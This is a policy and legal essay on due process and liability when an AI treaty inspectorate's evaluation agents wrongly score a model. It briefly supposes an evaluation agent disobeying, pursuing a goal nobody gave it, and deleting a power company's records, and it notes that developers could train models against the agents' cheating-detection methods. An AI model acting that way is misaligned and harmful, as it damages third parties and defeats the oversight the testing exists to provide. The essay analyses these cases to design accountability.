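| A supervised re-run | Little beyond the records | Up to 14 days | Only for tasks with a demonstrated fault |
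| Its own expert | Whatever the expert passes on | None, if named beforehand | A duty of secrecy |
| A named official who explains | Little | 2 days | Covers this finding only |
| Fixed deadlines | Nothing | 45 days in total | The same for both sides |

The records are the easiest demand to grant, since the mandate already lets State A read the scored tasks after the test. They should include any runs the agents repeated, and each reviewer's verdict and reasons. The inspectorate could keep its internal messages private, as the Commission does, because inspectors will stop writing down their doubts if they expect the accused state to read them.

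The Ministry of Justice proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as a photograph. A log of the commands the model typed is close to captured evidence, whereas an agent's verdict of "success" is generated. State A could therefore accept the log but dispute the verdict, and the inspectorate would then have to prove the verdict from the log without any presumption that the agent was right. If the inspectorate had lost the log of a disputed success, that success should not count towards a breach.

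The agents' instructions are the most sensitive item. A developer that knew how the agents look for cheating, or when they give up on a task, could train its next model accordingly. The inspectorate could write new instructions for every visit, but it would then have to measure the agents' error rates again each time. It would take less work to follow the Commission and show the instructions only to an outside expert whom State A chooses.

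State A might object that its best experts work for the company that built the model, and it may not want an outsider to see the company's secrets. It could then appoint a company employee to read the run records and an outsider to read the agents' instructions. The two could exchange questions about a particular run through the inspectorate, which would check that each answer revealed no more than necessary. This arrangement is clumsy, and two people who each see half of the evidence will miss some faults.

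A supervised re-run is the easiest of these demands to abuse, though it sounds the fairest. If State A could choose which tasks to repeat, it would choose those on which its model had done best. Suppose all 100 tasks were equally hard for the model. By chance alone, it would still have about 151 successes in the 200 runs of its 20 best tasks, and it would probably get only about 108 on a second attempt. Replacing the old results would cut the total from 542 to about 499 and clear State A, even though the first test was sound. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

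A short new test would be no better, because a model with a true success rate of 54.2% would score 50% or less in about 23% of 100-run tests, and State A could ask for another test if the first went badly. A full repeat of 1,000 runs would clear such a model by chance only about 0.4% of the time, but it would take as long as the original inspection.

The inspectorate should therefore repeat a task only if State A's experts have shown a specific fault in it, such as a scoring program that accepts wrong answers. It should repeat all ten runs with both sides watching, and the new results should stand whichever side they favor. If the two sides disagree about whether a fault exists, three arbitrators chosen as in paragraph 22 of the nuclear model could settle it. Some faults need no new runs, because the inspectorate can correct the scoring program and rescore the stored answers in an afternoon.

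State A will look for faults only among the successes, because faults among the 458 failures would count against it and it would not report them. If it opens a challenge, the inspectorate should be able to re-examine the same number of failed tasks, under the same rules and before the same arbitrators.

The meeting with the official who will sign the finding is the least burdensome demand. State A should be able to pick disputed runs and ask the official why each one counted. It might prefer to question the agent that did the scoring, but the inspectorate has wiped that agent's memory. A fresh copy could read the log and offer an explanation, but this would be a new interpretation rather than a recollection.

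The main argument against all of these rights is that a state that had broken the treaty could use each one in turn to delay a decision and keep its model on the market. Fixed dates would limit the delay. State A would receive the draft and the records on day 1 and send its objections by day 21, the minimum the Commission allows. The re-run and the meeting would be over by day 35, and the official would sign or refuse to sign by day 45. If State A missed a date, the official would go ahead without its answer. If the inspectorate handed over the records late, the later dates would move back by the length of the delay.

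Forty-five days is still a long time to leave a dangerous model in use. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case if the risk is urgent and the first evidence suggests a breach. A treaty could require State A to apply the extra safeguards from the day it receives the draft until the official decides, so that it would gain nothing by stalling. But if the finding turned out to be wrong, State A would have restricted a lawful model for six weeks and would want to know who would compensate it.

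## Who answers for a wrong finding

Suppose the official signs the finding that State A's model succeeded in 54.2% of runs. The governing body, in which the member states vote, declares a breach. Several members restrict trade with State A, which withdraws the model. Eight months later, during an inspection elsewhere, an engineer notices that the agents' scoring program accepts wrong answers to one type of question. The supplier had introduced the fault in an update shortly before State A's inspection, and it affected five of the 100 tasks. The model had answered wrongly in 45 of its 50 runs on those tasks, and the program had counted all 45 as successes. The correct total was 497 successes in 1,000 runs, or 49.7%, so State A had complied.

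Nobody acted in bad faith, but each link in the chain could have to answer for something:

| Link | What it could answer for | To whom | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Releasing an update with a fault | The inspectorate, under the contract | Damages, up to the contract's limit |
| Operator of the agents | Installing the update without checking it on known answers | The inspectorate | Discipline |
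| Reviewers | Reading some of the 45 runs without noticing the wrong answers | The inspectorate | Discipline or retraining |
| Signing official | Vouching for the review | The head of the inspectorate and the member states | Loss of the post |
| Head of the inspectorate | Having no rule on updates | The governing body | Censure or dismissal |
| Governing body | Declaring a breach that had not happened | State A, through a claim against the organisation | A vote to reverse the decision |
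| Member states that imposed sanctions | Breaking their own trade agreements with State A | State A, before whatever tribunal those agreements provide | Lifting the sanctions, perhaps compensation |

The reviewers missed the fault even though their random sample of 150 unflagged successes would have included about 14 of the 45 bad runs. Their job was to look for cheating, and nobody had asked them to check whether the answers were right. The official read ten flagged runs, none of which had this fault.

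State A has no contract with the supplier and no authority over the staff, so its claim is against the inspectorate, unless it wants to pursue the states that imposed sanctions.

### Whether the act was the inspectorate's

The fullest statement of the law on such claims is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). The Commission is a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN General Assembly. The Assembly took note of the articles that December, which did not make them binding, but courts have used them as guidance. Under article 4, an organisation commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

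Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, objects that the Commission carried rules written for states over to organisations. He thinks the difference between the two should have "rather radical consequences" for responsibility. An inspectorate, for instance, cannot raise taxes to pay a large award.

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* treats the conduct of an organisation's organs and agents as the organisation's own. An organ is any person or entity that has that status under the organisation's rules. An organisation's agent, in the legal sense, is an "official or other person or entity" whose job is "carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions".

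The signed finding is clearly the inspectorate's act, because an official issued it. It is less clear whether an evaluation agent is also an "agent" in law. It helps carry out one of the inspectorate's functions, and the Commission writes that organisations do not act only through natural persons. The International Court of Justice has also looked at the nature of a person's mission rather than their administrative position. On the other hand, the Commission was probably thinking of companies and public bodies when it wrote "entity". The Court's 1949 definition covers "any person" through whom the organisation acts, and nobody can charge software with a duty if that means the software must accept it.

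A treaty could settle the matter by stating that the evaluation agents' acts count as the inspectorate's own. Without such a clause, a tribunal could still hold the inspectorate responsible by treating the software as a tool, like a camera, and attributing its use to the staff who ran it. Under Article 9, an organisation is also responsible for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. An official who signs a finding based on the agents' scores arguably adopts their conduct on the inspectorate's behalf.

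The classification matters more when an evaluation agent disobeys. Under article 8, an organisation answers for an agent that exceeds its authority or ignores instructions, provided the agent was acting in an official capacity and within the organisation's functions. If software counts as an agent, the inspectorate could not escape responsibility by showing that it had forbidden the act, but if software is only a tool, the inspectorate might argue that all it did was give reasonable instructions. The UN declines responsibility for what peacekeepers do off duty. A lawyer might argue that an evaluation agent pursuing a goal nobody had given it was likewise off duty, so a treaty should rule that argument out.

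When a state lends the inspectorate staff or software, responsibility may depend on who controls them. Under article 7, the conduct of lent staff counts as the inspectorate's only if the inspectorate has "effective control" over it. The Commission cites the UN operation in Somalia in the 1990s, where several national contingents sought orders from their own governments before obeying the UN commander. It doubts that the UN could be responsible for what such forces did. By the same reasoning, if State B lent engineers who kept taking instructions from home and could change the agents' settings from there, State A might have a claim against State B.

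### Whether an honest mistake breaks any rule

Under article 10, an organisation breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. The articles do not generally require bad faith or carelessness, so honesty alone is not a defence. But they do not set out an organisation's duties, so State A has to name an obligation that the inspectorate broke.

Its best candidate is the mandate. Under the scoring rule, a success requires the model to do the task, and in 45 runs it had not. The inspectorate could reply that the rule obliged it to test with care, not to guarantee every score, and that the mandate is an internal decision rather than international law. The Commission reports that lawyers disagree about the status of an organisation's own rules, and concludes that breaking them is not always a breach of international law. The member states could avoid the dispute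 by writing into the treaty that the inspectorate must follow its mandate.

Nuclear safeguards agreements contain broader duties. Mayhew (2023) notes that they are treaties under international law, so their terms bind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as well as the state. The IAEA model agreement requires the Agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, and to avoid "undue interference" in its peaceful nuclear activities. A state that had to close a plant because of a false accusation could invoke both provisions, but a tribunal would probably ask whether the interference was undue given what the inspectors knew at the time. It might well decide that a mistake made despite reasonable care was not.

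Under wording like this, State A's case would depend on whether the rules required staff to try the scoring program on known answers after every update. If the rules did, and nobody ran that check, State A would have a good claim. If there was no such rule, the inspectorate could say that everyone had done what the member states asked, and State A would have to argue that running tests without such a check was itself careless.

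The member states could write a stricter duty into the treaty, requiring the inspectorate to reach correct findings. The inspectorate would then have to compensate every state it falsely accused, which would give its staff a financial reason to clear doubtful cases and so increase the number of missed violations. A duty of care avoids that incentive but leaves State A uncompensated when a careful inspection wrongly accuses it.

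Criminal law suggests a compromise. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides compensation for a person who has served a sentence and is then cleared by a newly discovered fact. The person does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but loses the right if they were responsible for the fact staying hidden. A similar rule for the inspectorate would compensate State A without accusing anyone. State A would get nothing if its experts had noticed the faulty scoring program during the 21 days for objections and kept quiet.

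### What the inspectorate would owe

If there was a breach, article 31 requires full reparation. This can be restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an apology. In June 1970, while governments were negotiating the IAEA's model agreement, the Agency's Director General wrote a note on its "international responsibility" for safeguards. He accepted that the Agency might sometimes owe satisfaction, but proposed to consider only restitution and payment.

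The inspectorate could withdraw the finding, but it could not restore State A's eight months of lost sales. Under article 36, compensation covers lost profits if the claimant can establish them. The company that built the model would bear most of the loss, so State A would be claiming on behalf of one of its nationals. The company might first have to use any available and effective remedy the inspectorate offered.

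NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how governments can settle responsibility for an honest mistake. American planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. A NATO spokesman soon said that the alliance had acknowledged responsibility "clearly, unambiguously, quickly" and expressed regret to the Chinese authorities. China received an apology within the year, along with $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims, but the money came from the United States alone rather than from NATO.

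State A's own conduct could reduce the sum, because Article 39 takes account of any wilful or negligent contribution by the injured side. The Commission mentions a shooting in the Congo in which the UN paid less compensation because the driver of the civilian vehicle had been negligent. If State A's experts had the records for three weeks and overlooked an obvious fault, the inspectorate could make the same argument.

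Suppose State A proves losses of $300 million and the inspectorate spends $150 million a year. The Commission recognises that organisations often cannot afford reparation but does not accept this as an excuse. Under article 40, the inspectorate must take steps to get the money from its members, and the members must do whatever its rules require of them. They do not owe State A anything directly just because they are members. Most governments that commented on this point agreed, as did the International Monetary Fund and the OPCW.

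Two governments suggested exceptions that would suit an AI inspectorate, and a treaty could adopt either. Iran argued that the burden should fall mainly on members whose decision-making role had contributed to the harm. Belarus proposed that members could be liable as a back-up where an organisation's work involved dangerous resources. Iran's proposal would make governments more careful about voting to declare a breach, but it could also discourage justified votes.

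A member state can also be responsible, for example if it accepted responsibility towards State A or coerced the inspectorate. If the inspectorate and a member are responsible for the same wrongful act, State A can claim against both but cannot recover more than it lost.

### Liability clauses in the nuclear and chemical treaties

The IAEA model agreement deals with nuclear accidents in paragraph 16 and with all other damage in paragraph 17, under the heading "International responsibility". East Germany's agreement, published in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), also puts the clause on other damage at number 17. It requires any claim by either side against the other for "damage resulting from the implementation of safeguards under this Agreement", except "damage arising out of a nuclear incident", to be settled "in accordance with international law".

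This keeps the Agency open to claims but gives a claimant little help. The clause sets no standard of care, puts no limit on the amount, and names no court. A state would have to rely on general law of the kind the Commission later wrote down. The state could take some claims to arbitration, such as one over a machine an inspector had broken, but not the most damaging kind, a claim that the Board had wrongly accused it.

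The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* takes the opposite approach to leaks. Under paragraph 22, the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality committed by members" of its staff, the Technical Secretariat. Paragraph 20 requires the Director-General to discipline staff who break the rules, and allows him to waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases. If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, a special commission considers the dispute.

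A state whose secrets leak can therefore see an individual punished but cannot hold the organisation liable. States accepted this for chemical plants, but an AI inspectorate would handle run records that may be worth far more to a competitor. If an inspectorate copied the wording, the exclusion might not cover a leak by an evaluation agent, because the agent is not a member of staff. The inspectorate could then be liable for leaks by its software but not for leaks by its staff.

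The exclusion covers leaks and does not mention wrong findings. Some governments have also legislated to protect themselves. The Australian law that implements the chemical treaty (Australian Government, 1994) has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc."

### Immunity and three court cases

The company that built State A's model might prefer to sue the inspectorate in an ordinary court. The inspectorate would almost certainly claim immunity, which protects an organisation from suit in national courts but does not remove its responsibility.

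Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's expert on the independence of judges. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia after he criticised the influence of business on the country's courts in a magazine interview. In a 1999 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune because he had spoken in the course of his mission. It added that immunity "is distinct from the issue of compensation" and that the UN may have to bear responsibility for damage its agents cause. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges, claimants must use a procedure that the UN provides, not a national court.

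The weakness of that arrangement became clear in Haiti. In October 2010 cholera broke out near a base of UN peacekeepers from Nepal and went on to kill nearly 10,000 people. Scientists traced the strain to the base's sewage. Victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011, and in 2013 it replied that their claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. They sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep its immunity after refusing them any other way to pursue their claims. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN was still immune.

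Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised that December and announced a plan for about $400 million to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small part of the total. The victims received an apology but no ruling on whether the UN had broken the law.

American courts are more open to suits against some other organisations. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian fishermen and farmers sued the World Bank arm that lends to companies over its $450 million loan to a coal-fired power station, which they said had damaged their land and water. The Supreme Court held 7–1 that a 1945 law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost, because the lower courts later found that their case mainly concerned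 conduct in India.

The ruling would probably not help State A's developer, because checking compliance with a treaty is not commerce, and the Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant wider immunity. The ruling might help the supplier, because private companies also buy software.

The supplier would have no immunity unless the treaty gave it some. The developer might therefore be able to sue only the supplier, even if the inspectorate's carelessness caused more of the harm. Suppliers will foresee this and ask the inspectorate to cover their losses, or they may refuse to sell.

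State A cannot bring a case against the inspectorate at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to contested cases there. But the Court can give advisory opinions to authorised UN bodies, and a treaty can require both sides to accept the opinion as decisive. The 1946 convention does this for disputes between the UN and its members.

### The moral crumple zone

If no court hears the case and the organisation is reluctant to admit fault, blame may fall on an individual. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having limited control over what happened.

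One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, so operators thought the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design that had misled them.

A 2018 accident in Arizona fits her description only in part, because the driver deserved some of the blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's safety management was inadequate. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

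In State A's case, the official's name is on the finding, and newspapers would print it. No one's name is publicly attached to the update, the missing check or the instructions to the reviewers. Governments that voted for sanctions would also find it convenient if one inspector had been careless. The OPCW's treaty rule on leaks has a similar result, since the staff member faces punishment and the organisation is not liable.

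An inspectorate could make this less likely by disciplining people only for failing to carry out a written duty when they had the time, information and authority to do so. Under that rule, the reviewers in the example would keep their jobs, because checking the answers was not their duty. The operator could be disciplined only if the procedures required a check after each update.

The inspectorate could also cover any personal claims against its staff, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The UN uses that threshold when it seeks to recover money from governments whose troops have caused damage. Investigators should use the review software's log to reconstruct what each person could see on the screen at the time before judging whether they should have noticed the error. Their report should examine decisions about staffing, deadlines and purchasing as well as the last human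 step.

Protecting officials from all consequences would go too far, because State A would then gain little from having a named person to deal with. An inspector who approved 80 runs without opening any of the records could also use Elish's idea as an excuse. The log of opened records would help distinguish such an inspector from one the software had misled.

The inspectorate could make the opposite mistake and blame the software for everything. This would be convenient for its staff, because an evaluation agent cannot object and a confidentiality clause may prevent the supplier from doing so. But it would leave in place the responsibility gap described in the debate over autonomous weapons, and hide the fact that someone decided to install an update without checking it.

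### Remedies short of a court

State A has several possible remedies that do not need a judge. The table also shows how they apply to damage done during a test and to a case where the inspectorate wrongly clears State B.

| Remedy | Wrong finding against State A | Damage during a test | Missed violation by State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public correction | Clears State A's name | Warns others who may be affected | Warns states that relied on the finding |
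| Independent inquiry | Establishes which check was missing | Establishes who controlled the faulty setting | Probably the most useful remedy |
| Ombudsman | Hears the developer as well as the state | Helps a small victim to make a claim | Receives warnings from staff or the public |
| Claims commission | Decides on breach and loss | Suits it well, as losses are concrete | Suits it badly, as many states share the loss |
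| Compensation fund | Can pay without proof of fault | Can pay quickly, up to a limit | Could pay victims, if it is large enough |
| Supplier contract | Recovers part of the cost | Can require insurance | Obliges the supplier to report faults |

A correction costs little, and State A may want it more than money. The inspectorate should send it to every government that received the finding, and the governing body should have to vote within a fixed time on whether to reverse its decision. The inspectorate should also rescore every inspection that used the faulty program. If there were 12 such inspections and the stored answers still existed, this might take a few days. Because the fault could only add successes, rescoring might clear other accused states but would not turn a compliant result into a violation.

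The value of an inquiry depends on its terms. After the genocide in Rwanda, an independent inquiry examined the UN's own conduct. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, responded in December 1999 by acknowledging a failure and expressing "deep remorse". The OPCW's Douma inquiry examined the leaks and did little to settle the dispute over the report itself. For State A, the terms should cover the inspectorate's software, procedures and management. The investigators should come from outside and have access to the supplier's records.

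In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsman for people on its list of Al-Qaida suspects, whose assets states must freeze. The ombudsman gathers information, hears the person's side and recommends whether to remove the name. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the responsible committee unanimously decides otherwise or refers the case to the Council. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same default. A finding that its ombudsman recommended withdrawing would then lapse unless governments acted to keep it.

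Claims commissions work best if they exist before anyone needs them. The UN's agreement with Haiti on the status of peacekeepers provided for one, but nobody ever set it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality commission is a better model, because the member states appoint it in advance. A commission also needs money. The one that handled claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait paid out about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue, but an inspectorate has no comparable source of money.

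A compensation fund would cover losses from false accusations. Suppose the inspectorate carries out 20 inspections a year, makes one false accusation in every 200 inspections, and causes a loss of $300 million each time. It would need to set aside $30 million a year, a fifth of the budget assumed above. If a false accusation came at the end of the second year, the fund would hold only $60 million, so it would need insurance or a promise of further payments from the members. Companies that receive oil by sea already pay into an international fund for victims of tanker spills. Developers of frontier models could pay a similar levy, provided that it didn't depend on whether they passed inspection.

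Supplier contracts are the easiest remedy to arrange, but software companies usually limit their liability, often to about a year's fees. A supplier that earned $10 million a year might therefore cover about 3% of State A's loss. The more valuable terms would be a duty to report every known fault immediately, a ban on updates during an inspection, and access to the supplier's test results after an accident.

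### Damage during a test

Suppose an evaluation agent looking for a missing tool connects to a power company in State A and deletes its billing records. This case is simpler than a dispute over a finding because the company can count its losses, and State A can more easily identify a breach when the mandate forbade outside connections. A clause like paragraph 17 of the nuclear model would cover the claim if the clause referred to damage from carrying out the inspection.

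The claim becomes harder if the tested model did the damage, as in the British and American test accidents of 2026. State A built the model, but the inspectors asked for its safeguards to be switched off and were in charge of the machines. The treaty could require whoever controlled the failed setting to pay. The inspectorate would pay if its engineer had left a connection open, and State A would if it had supplied a false plan of its own network. If both were at fault, a commission could divide the cost under a rule like article 39.

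The victim may also be in a country that never joined the treaty. The Commission notes that an organisation's internal rules cannot reduce what it owes to a non-member. A hospital in such a country would not be bound by a limit the member states agreed among themselves, but it could not use their claims commission unless the treaty opened it to outsiders.

The nuclear agreements deal with accidents partly through insurance. Article 16 of East Germany's agreement gives the Agency and its officials the same protection against nuclear accident claims, including any insurance, that national law gives the country's own nationals. An AI treaty could similarly require each inspected state to extend its cyber insurance to the inspectorate. Someone would still have to insure damage abroad, where a runaway test could do most of its harm.

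### When a missed violation has no obvious claimant

Suppose the inspectorate clears State B because the inspectorate's agents stopped testing too early, and criminals later use State B's model to shut down hospitals in several countries. An omission can be a wrongful act under the articles if the organisation had a duty to act. But State B broke the treaty and the criminals did the damage. The inspectorate would argue that the attack might have happened anyway, which would be hard to disprove.

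Under article 49, a state that has not been injured can sometimes make a claim if the organisation owed the broken duty to a group of states to protect their common interest. The state can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees that it will not happen again, and seek reparation for those the duty was meant to protect. The Commission warns that an organisation's duties to its members under its own rules do not necessarily qualify, so the treaty should say that the inspectorate owes careful testing to every member.

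Compensation among members would make little sense in such a case, because the same governments would pay and receive it. The hospitals and their patients would have a better reason to claim, but the articles cover only claims by states and organisations, and they would face the same immunity as the victims in Haiti. A fund that paid them without proof of fault might be their only realistic way to get money from the inspectorate.

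It would be most useful to find out why the agents failed, but the inspectorate's managers would prefer not to look, State B's allies would vote against an inquiry, and the supplier would want to protect its product. The treaty could require an inquiry whenever a model that the inspectorate had cleared played a part in a serious incident. It could also let a minority of members, perhaps a quarter, order one at any time. If State B still had the model and let the investigators in, they could rerun the failed tasks with more effort and compare the results with the original record.
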